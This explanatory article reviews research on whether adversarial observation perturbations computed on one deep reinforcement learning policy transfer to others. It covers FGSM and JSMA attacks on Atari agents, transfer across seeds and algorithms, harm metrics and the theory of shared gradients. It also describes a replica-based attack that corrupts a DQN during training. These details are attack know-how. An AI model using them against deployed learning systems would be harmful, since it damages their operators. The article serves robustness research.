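# Transfer of observation perturbations between reinforcement learning policies: training runs, architectures and algorithms

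## What does it mean for an observation perturbation to transfer between policies?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. The network receives an observation, such as a video game screen or a robot's joint angles, and outputs an action. The environment then produces a new observation and sometimes a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode. The trained network is the policy, a mapping from observations to actions.

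An observation perturbation is a small change to a policy's input that can make even a very good policy fail. It alters the numbers that reach the policy, within a fixed size limit, but leaves the environment unchanged. In Pong, for example, the perturbation doesn't move the ball or the paddles, but the policy receives a slightly wrong picture of them. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2021 to 2025, lists the environment, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself as the other targets of attack.

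An observation perturbation transfers between policies if it was computed from one policy and makes another play worse. Finding a harmful perturbation takes the least computation with gradients of the policy's own network, which requires its weights. An attacker without the weights may still be able to train a different policy on the same game, compute perturbations from that one, and add them to the observations of the policy under attack. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that this works on Atari games, but less well when the two policies have less in common.

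### A policy that plays Pong, and four ways to train it

Much of the evidence comes from Atari 2600 games such as Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball and a side scores a point by getting it past the other. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set an input format that later experiments kept. They turn the screen grey, shrink it, crop it to 84 × 84 pixels around the playing area, and stack the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. The policy's input is therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, which Huang and colleagues scale to lie between 0 and 1.

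These numbers pass through two convolutional layers (banks of small filters that slide across the image) and a layer of 256 units. The last layer has one output per available action. In Pong, the policy effectively chooses between moving the paddle up, moving it down and leaving it where it is. The meaning of the outputs depends on the learning algorithm.

DQN, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues, learns action values. Its output for action *a* in state *s* is an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the reward still to come if the agent takes *a* now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Training draws old moments of play at random from a memory and shrinks the squared error

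(r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

where r is the reward that followed, s′ the next state and γ a discount on later rewards. To keep exploring, the agent sometimes acts at random during training. Once trained, it takes the action with the highest value.

A3C learns a policy directly. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia et al., 2016) describes a network in which one output gives a probability for each action and another estimates V(s), the future reward expected from the current state. After every few steps of play, the algorithm compares the reward the agent earned with V's prediction, then raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers that of actions that did worse. Many copies of the agent play at once, and the variety in their play serves the same purpose as DQN's replay memory.

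TRPO also learns a policy directly, and its distinctive feature is a limit on how far each update can move the policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) improves the expected return while capping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), uses a simpler way to limit how far an update changes the policy. It clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action, typically to the range 0.8 to 1.2. Pushing the ratio further doesn't improve the objective, so the algorithm can reuse each batch of play several times without making the policy much worse.

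So DQN belongs to the family that learns action values, and A3C, TRPO and PPO to the family that learns a policy. The line is a little blurred. A3C learns V alongside the policy, and the two share every layer except the last, although V plays no part in choosing actions. Wu and colleagues also point to newer algorithms that combine features of both families. (The DQN and PPO papers use the letter ε for an exploration rate and a clipping range. Neither has anything to do with the ε below, which is the size limit on a perturbation.)

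### Making the perturbation

Most of the early experiments use the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The perturbation η is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, θ the network's weights, y the correct label and J the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from y. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only that direction, moves every pixel by the same amount ε, and needs only one gradient computation.

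The method is based on reasoning about linear functions. Suppose the output were a weighted sum of the inputs, wᵀx, and no input could move by more than ε. The output then increases most when each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the increase is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 28,224 inputs and weights that all had the same magnitude m, an ε of 0.001 would shift the output by about 28m, while random plus and minus steps of the same size would mostly cancel and shift it by about 0.17m. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that they are close enough to linear for the argument to work, and took the success of such a crude method as evidence.

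"Size" can mean several things. FGSM as written limits the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single input. Huang and colleagues also derive versions for the ℓ2 norm (the ordinary length of η as a vector) and the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). They scale the limits so that one ε gives all three versions the same allowance, with d the number of inputs:

- ℓ∞: η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)
- ℓ2: η = ε√d · ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂
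- ℓ1: spend a total budget of εd on the inputs with the largest gradients, changing each as far as it will go

For Pong, d is 28,224 and √d is 168. At ε = 0.001, the ℓ∞ version moves every pixel by 0.001, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image, so the perturbed screen rounds back to the original. The ℓ2 version has a total length of 0.168 and changes inputs most where the gradient is steepest. The ℓ1 version can change the inputs by a total of about 28, enough to push a few dozen of them from one end of their range to the other. In one of Huang and colleagues' Pong examples, the ℓ1 perturbation adds a fake ball below the real one.

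Values of ε are not always comparable across papers. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) omits the factor √d from its ℓ2 perturbation, so the ε of 2.4 in its Pong illustration would be about 0.014 on Huang and colleagues' scale.

The recipe needs a correct label for each input, such as "cat" for an image of a cat, but a policy's inputs, such as the frames of a Pong game, aren't labelled with the correct action. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the policy is good at its task and treat the action it rates highest, a*, as the correct one. The loss becomes J = −log π(a* | x), where π(a* | x) is the probability the policy gives to a*, and the perturbation is chosen to lower that probability.

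A3C and TRPO policies already put out probabilities. DQN does not: it takes the action with the highest Q-value with certainty. A tiny change to the input almost never alters which Q-value is highest, so the loss stays flat and its gradient is zero nearly everywhere, leaving FGSM with no direction to follow. The remedy is to turn the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, solely for the purpose of computing the perturbation:

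π(a | x) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ_b exp Q(x, b)

The gradient of the loss then works out as

∇ₓJ = Σₐ π(a | x) · [∇ₓQ(x, a) − ∇ₓQ(x, a*)]

Following the gradient lowers the value of the preferred action relative to the other actions, especially those with similar values. With Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, the softmax weights are about 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10, so the perturbation acts mainly on the gap between the top two actions. During play, DQN still picks the action with the highest Q-value.

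### Source, target, and what can differ between them

The source policy is the network whose gradients produce the perturbation, and the target policy is the network that receives the perturbed observations. Only the target plays the game. At each step, the source computes its preferred action and a gradient from the current frames, the attack adds the resulting perturbation to those frames, and the target acts on the altered frames. When the source and target are the same network, this is a white-box attack, which is the natural baseline for comparison. Transfer is the harm to the target when the source is a different network.

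The "correct" action in the loss is the one the source policy prefers on the clean frame. If the target policy would have chosen a different action on that frame, the perturbation was computed to discourage an action that the target was not going to take.

Two policies for the same game can differ in their initial weights, which a random seed fixes before training starts, and in the experience they collected. They can also differ in architecture, meaning the number, type and size of their layers. They can come from different algorithms, which use different losses, and DQN's outputs have a different meaning from those of the other algorithms.

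Experience is the only item on this list with no counterpart in image classification, where two networks usually learn from the same fixed set of pictures. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data. Mnih and colleagues noted in their 2013 paper that if moving left currently seems to be the best action, the agent's next training samples will come mostly from the left-hand side. A different seed therefore leads to different games as well as different starting weights, and Huang and colleagues suggested that policies for the same task might end up extracting quite different features from the screen.

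In practice the differences come in bundles. The table sets out what varies in each kind of comparison.

| Comparison | Initial weights | Experience | Architecture | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | same | same | same | same |
| Second network trained on the first one's stored play | different | same | similar | same |
| Cross-seed transfer | different | different | same | same |
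| Cross-architecture transfer | different | different | different | same |
| Cross-algorithm transfer, one shared network design | different | different | same | different |

A loss of harm between two seeds could thus come from the weights, the experience or both, and the cross-seed figure alone does not show which. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), Behzadan and Munir held experience fixed by training a second DQN of similar design on the same stored play as the first. More than 70% of the perturbations made for the first network also affected the second. This figure does not carry over to ordinary cross-seed transfer, because policies that each played their own games have less in common.

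Comparisons between algorithms should keep the network architecture fixed, as Huang and colleagues did by giving their DQN, TRPO and A3C policies the same one. If an experiment changes both the algorithm and the network, its result can't show which change affected transfer.

### Measuring the harm

The simplest measure is how much the target policy's return drops when the perturbation is added. Huang and colleagues average the return over ten games for each setting. Inkawhich and colleagues do the same and also show the score of a policy that acts at random. A target that falls to that score has lost all the advantage it gained from training. Raw returns can't be compared across games, because Pong scores run from −21 to 21 while scores in other Atari games reach into the thousands.

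Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, puts games on one scale with a measure called impact:

Impact = (Score_max − Score_set) / (Score_max − Score_min)

Score_max is the agent's score in a clean game, Score_set its score under the perturbation, and Score_min the score it gets by taking the worst possible action in every state. An impact of 0 means the perturbation did not lower the score, and an impact of 1 means it lowered the score to Score_min. The choice of Score_min matters when comparing papers. Random play usually scores higher than the worst possible play, so using it as Score_min makes the same attack look stronger.

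Instead of the score, one can measure the share of changed actions, which is the fraction of steps at which the target's action on the perturbed frames differs from its action on the clean ones. Both actions have to come from the same moment of the same game. Korkmaz records, for every state in a perturbed game, the action the agent took and the one it would have taken without the perturbation. Comparing a perturbed game with a separate clean game would also count differences in the states the agent reached, since a few changed actions can lead it to states it would not otherwise have reached. In Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, even the actions the agent would have taken without the perturbation differed considerably from those in clean games.

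A perturbation can change a policy's actions without lowering its return, so the number of actions changed and the loss in return can rank perturbations differently. Suppose a policy normally wins at Pong by 21 to 1, a return of 20, over a game of 1,000 decisions. Perturbation A changes 400 of those decisions, all while the ball is travelling away and the policy has time to recover, and the score stays 21 to 1. Perturbation B changes 40 decisions, two just before each of 20 balls arrives. The policy misses all 20 and loses by 10 to 21, a return of −11.

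| | Share of changed actions | Return | Impact (worst score −21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 40% | 20 | 0 |
| Perturbation B | 4% | −11 | 0.76 |

Judged by changed actions, A is ten times as strong as B, and by impact it does nothing at all.

A similar effect appeared in the game JamesBond, where Korkmaz compared computing a fresh perturbation for every frame with adding the same perturbation, computed from one frame of another episode, to every frame. The fresh perturbations should have fitted better, but their impact was only 0.10, against 0.61 for the fixed one. They scattered the agent's choices over different actions, while the fixed one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear the obstacles. These results came from an elastic-net method, which favours changes to few pixels; with another standard method, both impacts were below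 0.04. The example shows that which action a perturbation pushes the agent towards can matter more than whether the action changes, but it covers only one game and one method.

The remaining measure takes the perturbations that make the source policy fail and gives the share that also make the target fail. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) calls this the transferable ratio and measures it on simulated robots, where it depends heavily on direction. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, 98% of the adversarial states found on a PPO policy also worked against an A2C policy (A2C is a synchronous version of A3C). In the other direction, from A2C to PPO, the figure was 13%. A measurement therefore needs to state which policy was the source.

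The ratio can also make an attack look more effective than it is. If perturbations make the source fail in 10 states out of 1,000 and the target fails in 9 of those 10, the ratio is 90%, but the target still plays nearly as well as before. Behzadan and Munir's 70% is likewise a share of perturbations, so it does not measure how many points the target lost.

Any of these measures needs a comparison with random noise, because some policies fail under any disturbance. Inkawhich and colleagues found that small uniform noise alone significantly cut the scores of ordinary Atari agents. They therefore ran their transfer tests only on agents trained with noise, so that a drop in score would reflect the perturbation's direction and not just its presence. Korkmaz keeps the perturbation small enough that Gaussian noise of the same ℓ2 size has an impact of at most 0.08 in each of six games. Huang and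 colleagues report no such baseline for their 2017 experiments, so it is unclear how much of the harm to their targets random noise of the same size would have caused.

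## What did the first Atari experiments find?

Early in 2017, two papers tested whether perturbations transfer between game-playing policies. Huang and colleagues used four Atari games and three learning algorithms, and measured how much return the target lost. Behzadan and Munir, in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, used only DQN and a version of Pong, and counted how many perturbations also worked on another network. Both found transfer, but only Huang and colleagues compared it with a white-box attack on the same target, so only their results can be used to rank one kind of transfer against another.

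Researchers knew that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others, but Huang and colleagues thought the same method might fail between policies, because each policy gathers its own experience.

### Four games, three algorithms, one network

The games were Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Chopper Command the player flies a helicopter that protects a convoy of trucks. In Seaquest the player steers a submarine that rescues divers and shoots sharks. In Space Invaders the player fires a cannon from the bottom of the screen at rows of descending aliens. Pong has one opponent and one ball, whereas Chopper Command and Space Invaders show several enemies at once.

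Every policy used the network architecture that Mnih and colleagues designed for DQN in 2013. Its first layer has 16 filters of size 8 × 8 with a stride of four, and its second has 32 filters of size 4 × 4 with a stride of two. Every policy repeated each action four times. Because the layers were always the same, the experiments can't show how changing them would affect the results.

Training differed across the three algorithms. Each TRPO and A3C policy learned from 200 million steps of play, which took one and a half to two days. DQN also trained for two days, on a different type of machine, but Huang and colleagues don't report its total number of steps. The code for each algorithm also came from a separate project. Differences between DQN and the other two may therefore reflect the amount of training and the implementation as well as the algorithm.

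For each game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting weights, 60 in all. They kept only those that scored within 80% of the maximum over the last ten training iterations, up to three per game and algorithm. If the best policy scored 1,000, another would presumably have needed about 800 to qualify.

This filter makes sense for an attack that treats the policy's preferred action as correct, because a badly trained policy often prefers a wrong action. A target that plays badly also has little return to lose. But the filter limits the finding to pairs of successful policies. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether a mediocre source would produce equally harmful perturbations, or whether two policies that both play well are more alike than two picked at random.

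The comparisons represent attackers with different knowledge of the target. In the cross-seed case, the attacker knows the game, the learning algorithm and its settings, and the network architecture, but not the random starting weights, and can train another policy in the same way. In the cross-algorithm case, the attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm or its settings either and trains a policy with a different algorithm, but still knows the target's network architecture. Huang and colleagues tested every combination of source and target among the policies they had kept, using ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations and a range of values of ε.

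### The white-box baseline

White-box attacks lowered the return in all four games and for all three algorithms. ℓ∞ perturbations with an ε of 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases. A change that small disappears in an 8-bit image, so an attacker who could alter only the screen could not deliver it. The result is therefore better evidence of the networks' sensitivity than of what someone could do to a deployed system.

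Halving the return is also more severe in some games than in others. If a Pong policy's return falls from 20 to 10, the policy still wins 21 to 11, and the impact is 10/41, or 0.24. In a game where the worst possible score is zero, the same halving has an impact of 0.5. Huang and colleagues give the loss as a percentage for all games together, so the figure is a rough indication of severity, not a common scale for comparing games.

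Of the three kinds of perturbation, ℓ1 did the most damage at a given ε, though its changes are easier to see.

DQN policies were more susceptible than TRPO and A3C policies, most clearly with ℓ∞ perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues wrote that TRPO and A3C policies seem to be more resistant. Their caution was reasonable, because they had at most three policies for each game and algorithm and measured DQN's training in days rather than steps.

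Huang and colleagues had no random-noise baseline, but a concurrent white-box study, *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017), partly fills that gap for Pong. Kos and Song attacked A3C agents and found that random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected play, while FGSM perturbations did serious harm at much lower levels. Random noise of 0.05 or more also did severe damage. Their agents received smaller frames (42 × 42 pixels), so the thresholds may not carry over exactly. Still, it seems unlikely that an ε of 0.001 harmed Huang and colleagues' A3C Pong policies simply because any disturbance of that size would. Kos and Song did not run this check on DQN, the more fragile algorithm, and did not test transfer between policies.

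### The ranking

Perturbations hurt the target policy less when the attacker knew less about it. White-box perturbations lowered the return most, followed by perturbations from another seed and then those from another algorithm. Even cross-algorithm perturbations cut the return significantly in most games, especially at larger values of ε.

Huang and colleagues plot these results as curves in three sets, one each for A3C, TRPO and DQN policies. Each set compares the white-box attack, cross-seed transfer and cross-algorithm transfer as ε grows. The paper has no table of the plotted returns, so it shows the order of the three cases much more reliably than the size of the gaps between them.

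That distance depends on ε. At an ε of zero the target receives clean frames, so the three curves must start from the same return. At a large enough ε they can meet again, since no perturbation can push the return below the worst possible score. A claim that cross-seed transfer preserves a given share of the white-box harm would therefore need to specify ε.

Such curves also show how much larger ε must be for a transferred perturbation to cause a given amount of harm. Cross-algorithm perturbations did more of their damage at larger ε, which suggests that an attacker can make up for some missing knowledge by using a bigger perturbation, though a bigger one is easier to notice.

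The four games don't contribute equally to the ranking:

- In Pong, DQN policies were especially sensitive to their own ℓ∞ perturbations. This makes transfer to them look weaker by comparison. A perturbation from an A3C policy could cost a DQN target just as much return as it costs a TRPO target and still fall further short of the white-box attack, because the white-box attack on DQN is so strong.
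- Space Invaders has the same complication. Its many enemies make it a quite different game from Pong, so the extra sensitivity of DQN does not seem to be peculiar to a screen with one ball and two paddles.
- Seaquest shows the same sensitivity in DQN, but it has a hole in the data. Only one of its five A3C policies passed the filter. With no other A3C policy to act as the source, there is nothing to measure for cross-seed transfer, and an A3C target in Seaquest allows only a comparison between the white-box attack and cross-algorithm transfer.
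- Chopper Command is the one game that Huang and colleagues leave out when they list where ℓ∞ perturbations hit DQN especially hard. White-box attacks did lower the return there too.

They write that cross-algorithm transfer does significant harm "for most games", which implies at least one exception. They don't name it in the text or say whether it was the same game for all three target algorithms.

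For TRPO and A3C targets, the cross-algorithm results also pool perturbations from both algorithm families. A TRPO target, for example, is attacked with perturbations from A3C policies, which belong to the same family, and from DQN policies, which don't. If those from A3C transferred well and those from DQN transferred badly, the pooled result would fall somewhere in between. For DQN targets, both sources belong to the other family. The 2017 plots therefore show that perturbations are less effective when the algorithm changes, but they can't show whether the loss is greater between families than within one.

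The ranking nearly disappears with ℓ1 perturbations. For most combinations of game and algorithm, perturbations computed from a policy trained with a different algorithm were almost as effective as white-box ones. Large changes to a few pixels, such as the fake ball in Pong, may mislead any policy that plays the game, but Huang and colleagues did not test any explanation. The differences may also be small because some targets were already close to their worst score, where weaker and stronger attacks give similar results, since ℓ1 perturbations did the most damage at each ε.

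### How many pairs of policies lie behind the ranking

Transfer has a direction, so two policies make two ordered pairs, one with each as the source. The number of pairs for one game and one target algorithm depends on how many policies passed the filter. The table's last column assumes that three policies passed for each of the other two algorithms, which gives six possible sources.

| Policies kept for the target algorithm | White-box cases | Ordered cross-seed pairs | Ordered cross-algorithm pairs |
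|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Each combination of game and algorithm could supply at most six cross-seed pairs, so the 12 combinations could supply at most 72. Huang and colleagues mention Seaquest with A3C as one example of several combinations with a single surviving policy, which cannot form a cross-seed pair. At least two combinations therefore supplied no pairs, and the total is at most 60. The full ranking, from white-box through cross-seed to cross-algorithm, can be checked in at most ten of the 12 combinations.

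The six pairs give less information than six independent pairs would, because they come from only three policies. Each policy is the source in two pairs and the target in two others, so one unusual policy would affect two thirds of the data. Playing ten games for each result averages out luck during play, such as where the enemies appear, but not luck during training, which decides what kind of policy a seed produces. Luck during training can have a large effect, as in Seaquest, where four of the five A3C seeds failed to come close enough to the best one.

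In the table, the cross-algorithm result rests on at least three times as many pairs as the cross-seed result. The middle place in the ranking has the least support. The order is believable because it appeared as a general pattern across several games, algorithms and norms, not because of the number of policies within any one of them.

Later experiments on other kinds of agent suggest that averages over sources can hide large differences between them. *ARB4WM* (June 2026) tested transfer among agents of the Dreamer family, which learn a model of their environment and use it to train a policy. On Reacher, a task where a simulated arm must reach a target, the average loss was about 0.76 to 0.77 of the maximum score when the perturbations came from one variant of Dreamer, and 0.55 to 0.56 when they came from Dreamer itself. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested transfer across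 algorithms, using robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward. Transfer was limited on the easiest task, but in most cases the transferred perturbations did more harm than random noise, and the gap grew as the tasks became harder. Neither experiment repeats the Atari test, but both suggest that transfer depends on the particular source or task, which the 2017 summary leaves out.

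### A second network trained on the same stored play

Behzadan and Munir studied transfer for a different reason. They wanted to corrupt a DQN while it was still learning and expected the attacker not to have its weights, so they needed perturbations computed on one network to work on another.

They wrote their own version of Pong in Python, with a scripted opponent of modest skill. The DQN received four stacked frames of 80 × 80 pixels and could move its paddle up, move it down or keep it still. It reached a winning average of 51% after about 1.5 million iterations, or 16 hours, and more than 80% after two weeks of training. The experiment sampled the network during training, so it includes networks that played well below expert level, whereas Huang and colleagues discarded their weaker policies.

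At regular intervals during training, Behzadan and Munir copied the network and drew 100 observations at random from its stored play. For each observation, they picked a random action other than the network's preferred one and computed a perturbation meant to make the network choose that action. Huang and colleagues had a less demanding goal, which was only to push the policy away from its preferred action.

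They computed the perturbations with FGSM, using a fixed size limit, and with JSMA, the Jacobian saliency map algorithm, which works out how strongly each input affects each output and then changes the inputs that do most to favour the chosen action. On the network they were made for, JSMA perturbations always succeeded, at every stage of training. The success rate of FGSM fell by about one percent for every 100,000 further training observations.

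Behzadan and Munir then gave the perturbed observations to the other Q-network, which had learned from the same stored play, and more than 70% of the perturbations from each method affected it too. Since both networks learned from the same experience, the failures to transfer must come from the random starting weights and the randomness of training, such as which stored moments each update drew, provided that the networks' similar architectures were in fact identical.

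With 100 observations, a share of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the true share at any one stage could easily be several points higher or lower. Behzadan and Munir also don't define what it means for a perturbation to affect the other network. It could mean that the network took the action the attacker had picked, or only that its action changed.

Either reading needs a comparison with clean frames. Suppose the attacker picks "down", and the other network would have moved down on the clean frame anyway. If success means taking the picked action, this case counts even though the perturbation didn't change the action. Behzadan and Munir don't report how often the two networks preferred the same action on clean frames, or how often random noise of the same size changed the other network's choice.

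They then used transfer to attack the learning process. The attacker first trains a DQN to lose at Pong by rewarding it with the opposite of the game score. When the target starts to learn, the attacker trains a replica of it on the same observations. At each step, the losing policy supplies an action, JSMA finds a perturbation that makes the replica choose that action, and the target receives the perturbed frame. The target's reward soon fell below that of a DQN that was not attacked, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

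This shows that perturbations computed on a replica were good enough to spoil the target's training. There was no white-box version of the attack for comparison, so it doesn't show how much better the attack would have worked with the target's own weights. The harm also differs from that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where the targets had finished training and would play normally again once the perturbations stopped. In Behzadan and Munir's attack, the target learns from the perturbed frames, so the damage becomes part of the policy.

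Neither of the 2017 transfer tests varied network design on purpose. Huang and colleagues gave every policy the same layers, and Behzadan and Munir describe their second network only as similar to the first. Later accounts have sometimes credited these tests with showing more than they did. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, cites Behzadan and Munir as confirmation that perturbations transfer "across different network architectures". The misreading may come from their assumption that the attacker does not know the target's exact architecture and has to guess it from the type of input. Their experiment did not include a replica with the wrong architecture.

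## Why would a perturbation made for one policy affect another?

An attacker who computes a perturbation from the source policy uses no information about the target, so the perturbation can harm the target only if the target is sensitive to the same changes in the input. For small perturbations, a short calculation shows how much sensitivity the two policies need to share. It is harder to explain why they would share any, and most of the evidence on this comes from image classifiers.

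### How much of the white-box effect survives

For a frame x, the target DQN's action margin is m = Q(x, a*) − Q(x, b), the gap between the Q-values of its chosen action a* and its next best action b. The gradient of Q(x, b) − Q(x, a*) with respect to the input, g_T, is the direction that shrinks this margin fastest. A small perturbation η shrinks the margin by about ηᵀg_T, the sum of each input's change times the gradient at that input. For a policy that outputs probabilities, log-probabilities replace the Q-values.

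FGSM sets each change to ε or −ε, according to the sign of the source gradient g_S. Where g_S and g_T have the same sign, an input contributes +ε|g_T,i| to the sum, and where the signs differ it contributes −ε|g_T,i|. Let ‖g_T‖₁ be the sum of the absolute entries of g_T, and q the share of that sum on inputs where the signs agree. Then

shrinkage ≈ ε‖g_T‖₁ · [q − (1 − q)] = ε‖g_T‖₁ · (2q − 1)

and the target changes its action once this exceeds m. A perturbation that follows the target's own margin gradient has q = 1 and shrinks the margin by ε‖g_T‖₁, so transfer multiplies the white-box effect by 2q − 1. The same formula gives the change in the target's loss if g_T is the loss gradient.

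Suppose the target is an Atari policy with 28,224 inputs, the margin is 0.2, and the entries of the target's gradient have an average absolute value of 0.01. Then ‖g_T‖₁ is about 282, and a white-box attack needs an ε of 0.2/282, or about 0.0007.

| Share of gradient mass with matching signs (q) | Share of the white-box effect | ε needed to change the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.0007 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.0014 |
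| 0.6 | 20% | 0.0035 |
| 0.55 | 10% | 0.0071 |
| 0.504 (typical of random signs) | 0.75% | 0.095 |

At q = 0.55 the signs agree only slightly more often than they disagree, and the attacker needs ten times the ε it would need if they all agreed. At the same ε, the perturbation is still about 13 times as effective as random signs if the gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian. Random signs typically have an effect of ε‖g_T‖₂, and under that assumption the ratio of ‖g_T‖₂ to ‖g_T‖₁ is √(π/2)/√28,224, or 0.75%.

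Real gradients are probably more concentrated than Gaussian ones. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, set the pixels of Atari frames to zero one at a time and recorded how far the value of the agent's choice fell. For ordinary agents in four games, the resulting 84 × 84 maps had ratios of ‖·‖₁ to ‖·‖₂ between 33 and 54, while Gaussian entries would give about 67. If gradients are as concentrated as these maps, random signs would achieve roughly 0.9% to 1.5% of the white-box effect, which is still far below 10%.

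When a few inputs carry much of the gradient's mass, the share of matching signs can also be a poor guide to transfer. Suppose 1% of the inputs, perhaps those around the ball in Pong, carry 20% of the mass, and the two policies' signs match on all of them and on half of the other inputs. Only 50.5% of the signs match, but they carry 60% of the mass (q = 0.6), so the perturbation keeps 20% of its effect.

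If q is below one half, the perturbation makes the target more likely to choose its original action. This can happen when the source's perturbation pushes towards the action the target was already going to take.

An ℓ2 perturbation of length r shrinks the margin by r‖g_T‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between g_S and g_T, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived this result for classifiers in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. They noted that it assumes the loss is nearly linear over the length of the perturbation, which is more plausible for small perturbations and strongly regularised models.

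For DQN, the formula suggests that a weak transferred perturbation overturns only decisions with small margins, where the network predicts almost the same reward for both actions. If those predictions are accurate, these decisions affect the return least, and the loss of return could shrink by more than the factor 2q − 1. The 2017 Atari experiments can't confirm this because they measured returns and not gradients.

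### Harmful directions that two models share

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, asked how many mutually perpendicular perturbations can fool a classifier on the same image. If a perturbation needs a cosine of at least α with the gradient to succeed, at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular perturbations can succeed, which is 44 when α = 0.15.

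They tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They found an average of 44 such directions per image for one fully connected network, and 25 of them also fooled a second, deeper network. For a pair of convolutional networks, which are closer in design to Atari policies, the figures were 15 and 2.

They also measured the distance from images to each model's decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the image, even in random directions. Between two neural networks, the average distance to the source model's boundary was 1.64 in the direction of the perturbation, and the gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. Perturbations of length 5 were therefore more than long enough to cross both.

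Atari perturbations are much smaller than those used on digits. A perturbation of length 5, spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, changes each pixel by about 0.18, whereas Huang and colleagues found heavy white-box damage at a change of only 0.001 per pixel. The success of an imperfectly aligned perturbation against a digit classifier may therefore be weak evidence that one of the size used in Pong would also work.

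*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) later found that the distance to the boundary grows smoothly, and less than proportionally, as one adds perpendicular directions. This supports the idea that one network has many sensitive directions, but doesn't show how many of them another network shares.

Perturbations do not always transfer, even between two accurate models of the same task. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell threes from sevens, and more than 60% of the perturbations transferred. They then altered two central pixels so that the product of their values was negative in every three and positive in every seven. The quadratic model could use this signal, but the linear model could not. Both models remained easy to fool, but perturbations made for either one no longer transferred to the other.

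### Smoother sources make better perturbations

Demontis and colleagues tested their derivation on handwritten eights and nines and on Android apps, some of them malware. They trained several kinds of classifier, from linear models to neural networks, each with strong and with weak regularisation. Regularisation penalises complicated solutions during training, so the strongly regularised models were smoother. For the digits, they trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment ten times.

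The cosine between the gradients correlated with the ratio of transferred to white-box error, as the derivation implies. Smoother models were also better sources on average, even with only a fifth of the training data. In an irregular model, a steep slope at one point can lead to a dip that other models lack, and a perturbation that exploits it may have no effect on them. Smoother models were harder to fool as targets, though, because within each kind of classifier the smoother version had smaller gradients.

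They warn against comparing gradient sizes between different kinds of classifier. In the digit experiment, a logistic model had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. The margin formula shows why the warning also applies to policies: vulnerability depends on the ratio of gradient to margin. If one DQN's Q-values are ten times another's, its gradients and margins are both ten times as large, so it takes the same ε to change either network's action.

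These results suggest that an attacker should train a smooth source policy. The 2017 Atari experiments didn't test this, because they varied the source's seed and algorithm but not its smoothness.

### Patterns that are useful but easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers are sensitive to the same perturbations because of patterns in their training data. They define a feature f as any function of the input. With labels y of +1 and −1, f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if a small allowed perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. Classifiers are trained only for accuracy, so they will use non-robust features even if people can't see them. Two classifiers trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation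 that reverses a feature they share makes both misclassify the input.

To test this, they changed each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier classified it as a randomly chosen class, and relabelled the photograph with that class. To a person, the labels look wrong. They then trained a new network on these images alone. It correctly classified 63.3% of unmodified photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. So the perturbations contained patterns that help to classify ordinary images.

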